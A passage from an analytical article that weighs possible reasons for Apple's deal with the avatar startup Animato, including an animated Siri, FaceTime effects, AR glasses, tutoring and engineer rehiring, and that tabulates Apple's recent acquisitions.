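As a simplified example, suppose the software starts with an average face, on which fully opening the jaw lowers a point on the lip by 12 mm. The camera records the user's lip dropping by 6 mm, so the software sets the jaw to 0.5 and the avatar half opens its mouth. Later the user yawns and the lip drops by 15 mm, further than the average face allows. The software changes this user's "jaw open" shape so that it lowers the point by 15 mm. The next time the lip drops by 6 mm, the software sets the jaw to 0.4. A real system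 adjusts many shapes at once, and does so gradually because a single bad measurement could otherwise distort the model.

Another patent is closer to Animato's work. AppleWorld.Today's *Apple granted patent for ‘Avatar Modeling and Generation’* describes a system that builds a personal avatar from data on many other people and a small sample of the user's own face. Sound as well as video can drive the avatar. The system can also account for emotional state and model the face, tongue and lips separately before combining them. Apple wrote in the patent that existing avatar systems needed powerful processors and generally worked poorly on phones, the same problem Animato faced with Call Annie.

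Apple had therefore already worked on animating faces from sound, and a few engineers from Animato are unlikely to bring a technique that is entirely new to it. They could bring experience with a finished product, which a research group with a good patent may lack. That experience includes hearing users complain about problems such as phones getting hot and avatars nodding in a creepy way.

Patents are also a poor guide to a company's plans. A news report about a "new" Apple application may concern an old invention. For example, the title and basic idea of the EPFL work were about a decade old when the June 2024 application appeared.

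### Memoji and video-call effects

MacRumors mentioned Memoji alongside Personas as avatar technology that Apple already offers, but did not predict a new version. One of its readers joked that Apple could now release new Memoji with every iOS update.

Animato Studio fits this use better than Call Annie because it let Mac users appear on video calls as fantasy figures or anime characters. Apple could offer something similar in FaceTime, or build it into the Mac's camera settings so that it works with any video app.

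Another MacRumors reader wondered whether Apple wanted avatars because they use less data than video. If a phone sends 50 numbers for each frame, at 16 bits per number and 30 frames a second, it transmits 24 kilobits a second, while an ordinary video call often needs 1,000 or more. However, the other person's device needs software that can draw the character, so avatars would not save data on an ordinary Zoom call. Apple also doesn't need Animato for this, since it already has its own face-tracking software.

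Apple has good reason to keep impersonation tools out of FaceTime, so some features of Animato Studio would suit it badly, such as the face swap and the option to look like a politician. A feature that changes a caller's whole appearance in live video would be better evidence that Apple was using Animato's technology than another set of cartoon heads, because it would be closer to Animato Studio.

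### A face for Siri

Call Annie was an assistant with a face, so among Apple products it would most resemble an animated Siri. Road to VR came closest to proposing one when it suggested that Apple might want realistic AI avatars, but for headsets and glasses. Most of the evidence for an animated Siri comes from reports published before the deal.

In August 2025 Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple was planning a tabletop robot and wanted to give Siri a "visual personality" on it. According to his report, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple plans to expand into AI robots, home security and smart displays* (2025), prototypes had a display of roughly 7 inches on a motorised arm, and some people who knew the product called it the "Pixar Lamp". Siri would hold back-and-forth conversations, for example to plan a trip. The approach, called Bubbles, reminded Gurman of Clippy, the animated paper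 clip in Microsoft Office in the 1990s.

Apple had tested a Siri that looked like an animated version of the Finder logo, the smiling face on the Mac, according to MacRumors' *Siri to Get New Design on iPhone and iPad* (2025). Apple was also considering designs closer to Memoji. It planned to release the robot in 2027. It was unclear whether Siri would get a lifelike avatar on phones and tablets too.

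The timing fits, because Apple reported the Animato deal five months later, but the style is a weaker match. A smiling square needs far less detail than Annie's face, though it would still have to move its mouth in time with speech, look attentive and stop talking when the user interrupts. Apple may not need a face at all to give a robot character. TidBITS's *Could Apple’s Research Robot Bring Personality Back to Hardware Design?* (2025) describes Apple research on how robots might interact more naturally with people through posture and gestures. 9to5Mac's commentary on the Bloomberg report, *Reported plans for Apple’s tabletop robot seem both excellent and awful*, is positive about the idea of a Finder face but describes giving the robot a personality as something that could be a huge gamble.

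The Siri that Apple introduced in 2026 is much plainer. Apple announced "Siri AI" on 8 June with a chat interface and its own app (Kahney, 2026, *Siri gets major redesign with chat interface and dedicated app*). It was due on iPhones on 14 September as an English-language beta (Crosley, 2026, *Apple's September 2026 Event, Verified on Apple's Pages*), but not in the EU. Apple blamed the DMA, the same law that made the Animato deal public, for the delay on iPhones and iPads there (Telecompaper, *Apple claims DMA rules are delaying Siri AI launch in the EU*). Apple's website also describes a "multi-colored Siri AI glow" on the HomePod speaker, which MacRumors took as a hint about that speaker's future (*Will the Full-Sized HomePod Get Siri AI?*, 2026).

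Apple also seems wary of making Siri too human. *Apple insists new Siri AI isn't a chatbot* (Spoonauer, 2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, describing Siri as an "integral but conversational tool" and not a separate chatbot. *Apple Reminds Siri AI That It's A Software* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Apple instructs Siri AI that it is software, without emotions, a body, a gender or a personal history. Annie, by contrast, introduced itself as a friend and talked about its yoga habits. A smiling Finder icon would fit Apple's instructions, but a realistic woman's face would be an odd choice.

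Apple could still use some of Animato's work in a Siri without a face. Animato's one known patent application appears to concern spoken conversation, so helping Siri handle interruptions better is a more plausible use than creating an animated character. The deal probably contributed little to the first version of Siri AI, because Apple announced that version less than five months after reporting the deal.

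An animated Siri would suit a home device with a screen. In July, MacRumors' *All-New Apple Home Hub Reportedly Launching as Soon as October* (2026) reported plans for a hub with a speaker, a 7-inch display and Siri AI as a core feature, to be released between October and early 2027. If Siri gets a face on such a device, lip movements that accurately match its speech would be better evidence of Animato's influence than smiling and blinking alone.

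### Avatars on future glasses

Road to VR also suggested that Apple might want AI avatars for augmented-reality glasses, which would place digital images over the wearer's view of the real world. These glasses are rumoured to follow Apple's first smart glasses, which were still in development.

Such glasses could show the wearer an AI character, much as Call Annie did on a phone. They might also need an avatar of the wearer for calls. Vision Pro has room for sensors that look at the eyes and mouth, but glasses worn in the street have less room for sensors and batteries, and might capture very little of the wearer's face. The software would then have to estimate more of the expression from the voice, as an AI-driven avatar does, and Animato's experience could help with this. The estimate would be imperfect, because a voice does not reveal where someone is looking or whether they smile while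 another person talks.

One problem with using Call Annie's design in glasses is that it took so much processing power that it heated up some phones. Apple could do the heavy processing on an iPhone in the wearer's pocket, but sending pictures back and forth would add a delay. If an Apple patent application combined speech with partial views of a face and named an inventor from Animato, it would support the glasses explanation long before any glasses went on sale.

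### Language tutoring

The EU entry lists tutoring as well as video chats as uses for Animato's software, so Apple could in principle use it to make a language tutor. AppleInsider, MacRumors, Road to VR and Mendes did not predict this in their reports.

Animato's staff presumably learned something about what language learners want. But Apple does not appear to have obtained any teaching material, and Annie's lessons were mostly conversations. Apple could add conversation practice to Siri without an avatar, although Siri AI would first have to support more languages. Job advertisements for language teachers or course designers would be a sign that Apple was serious about language teaching. Without such a sign, language teaching is the weakest of the explanations.

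### Rehiring engineers who know Apple's chips

The best evidence for a simpler explanation is that Francesco Rossi had earlier worked at Apple on neural networks for Photos. AppleInsider reported this but did not argue for that explanation. Rossi later became an engineering manager there and moved to "cool projects" in AI and machine learning in 2021.

Engineers with this background would be useful to Apple whether or not avatars succeed. An iPhone showing an animated character at 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds for each frame. If the neural network takes 25 of them, 8 are left to draw the picture and do everything else. An engineer who cuts the network's time to 10 milliseconds leaves 23 for the other work and also reduces the phone's energy use. The same skill helps with photo editing, speech recognition and other features that run on the device.

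Apple had reason to want the legal protection of the licence and the patent applications even if it never planned to release an avatar, so they don't count against this explanation. The missing evidence about the staff is a more serious problem. If Rossi and the others with relevant experience turned down Apple's offers, this explanation might describe only what Apple hoped to get.

The team that the engineers joined would be the best clue to Apple's purpose. If they work on Photos, the avatars were probably incidental to the deal, but if they work on Siri or Vision Pro, the other explanations become more likely. LinkedIn profiles and research papers could reveal this fairly soon. Patent applications would take longer, since one filed in mid-2026 would normally become public around the end of 2027.

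Rehiring is the most likely explanation, partly because it requires few assumptions. Almost every AI startup has engineers Apple could use, so this explanation would fit dozens of deals, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would rule it out.

### Whether Apple's other deals form a pattern

MacRumors counted Animato as Apple's second acquisition of a digital avatar company in just over a year, after TrueMeeting. Apple has made other deals recently, many of them listed in MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition*, so these two seem weaker evidence of an avatar strategy than they would alone.

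Boyce (2025) reported the terms for TrueMeeting and WhyLabs, and *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* (Bergmann, 2026) gives those for Huxe. Mendes described the arrangements with Mayday Labs and PromptAI as similar to Animato's but gave no dates. The dates in the table are approximate. Apfelpatient notes that the EU list dates Apple's acquisition of Pixelmator to 11 February 2025, although it places the deal itself in November 2024.

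| Date | Company | Field | What Apple obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | TrueMeeting | Avatars that copy the user | Assets and staff |
| 24 January 2025 | WhyLabs | Monitoring of AI systems | Staff |
| October 2025 | Kuzu | Databases | The company |
| October 2025 | invrs.io | AI-guided design | Its only employee and certain assets |
| January 2026 | Animato | Avatars for video chats and tutoring | A right to hire, a non-exclusive licence and patent applications |
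| January 2026 | Patchflyer | Colour grading for photos and film | The company and its owner's services |
| January 2026 | Q.ai | AI for audio | The company, for close to $2 billion |
| February 2026 | Rabbit 3 Times | App design | Certain assets and a right to hire |
| March 2026 | SigScalr | Analysis of computer logs | Certain assets and staff |
| June 2026 | Huxe | Personalised audio | A right to hire and a non-exclusive licence |
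| June 2026 | Ascend.io | Automated data processing | A right to hire, a non-exclusive licence and certain patents |
| 2026 | PlasmaSolve | Materials science | All the shares and a right to hire |
| Before May 2026 | Mayday Labs | Calendar software | Similar to Animato, according to Mendes |
| Before May 2026 | PromptAI | Computer vision | Similar to Animato, according to Mendes |

Only two of these 14 companies specialised in avatars, which could be a coincidence. If each deal fell at random into one of 30 equally likely fields, the chance that at least two would share a field is about 97%. The chance of two or more in a field chosen in advance, such as avatars, is only about 8%. Apple's deals aren't random, and it already had Personas to improve, so the second avatar deal is some evidence of continuing interest. That evidence is weaker because reporters noticed the pair afterwards and could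 equally have noticed a pair in another field.

One could also read the deals in the same table as an audio strategy. Apple paid close to $2 billion for Q.ai, far more than it probably paid for Animato. Huxe's founders had worked on NotebookLM, Google's AI tool for notes and research. Their app turned a user's email and calendar into a spoken daily briefing and created podcast-style conversations, according to Mendes. Even Animato could fit this strategy, because its known patent application concerns spoken conversation.

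The terms do not suggest that Apple wants to make avatars either. Apple agreed to almost the same arrangement with Huxe, an AI audio startup, except for the patent applications. Levytam (2026) noted in *Apple Strikes AI Audio Deal With Huxe, Founded by Former NotebookLM Developers* that Apple had not bought Huxe outright, and Bergmann found no public information on the price or on who had moved to Apple.

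TrueMeeting and Animato also differed from each other. TrueMeeting copied a real person's face, and its staff joined a development centre in Israel. Animato was a Californian company best known for an avatar that didn't represent a real person. No public evidence shows that the two teams work together. A shared patent or a product using both kinds of avatar would be much stronger evidence of a single strategy than the fact that both companies made digital faces.

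The list suggests that Apple often obtains small teams with specialised skills, along with some legal right to what they have made, in fields as different as materials science and colour grading. Apple reported the invrs.io deal to the EU even though that company had only one employee, so an entry in the database is not evidence that Apple has big plans for a startup's technology.
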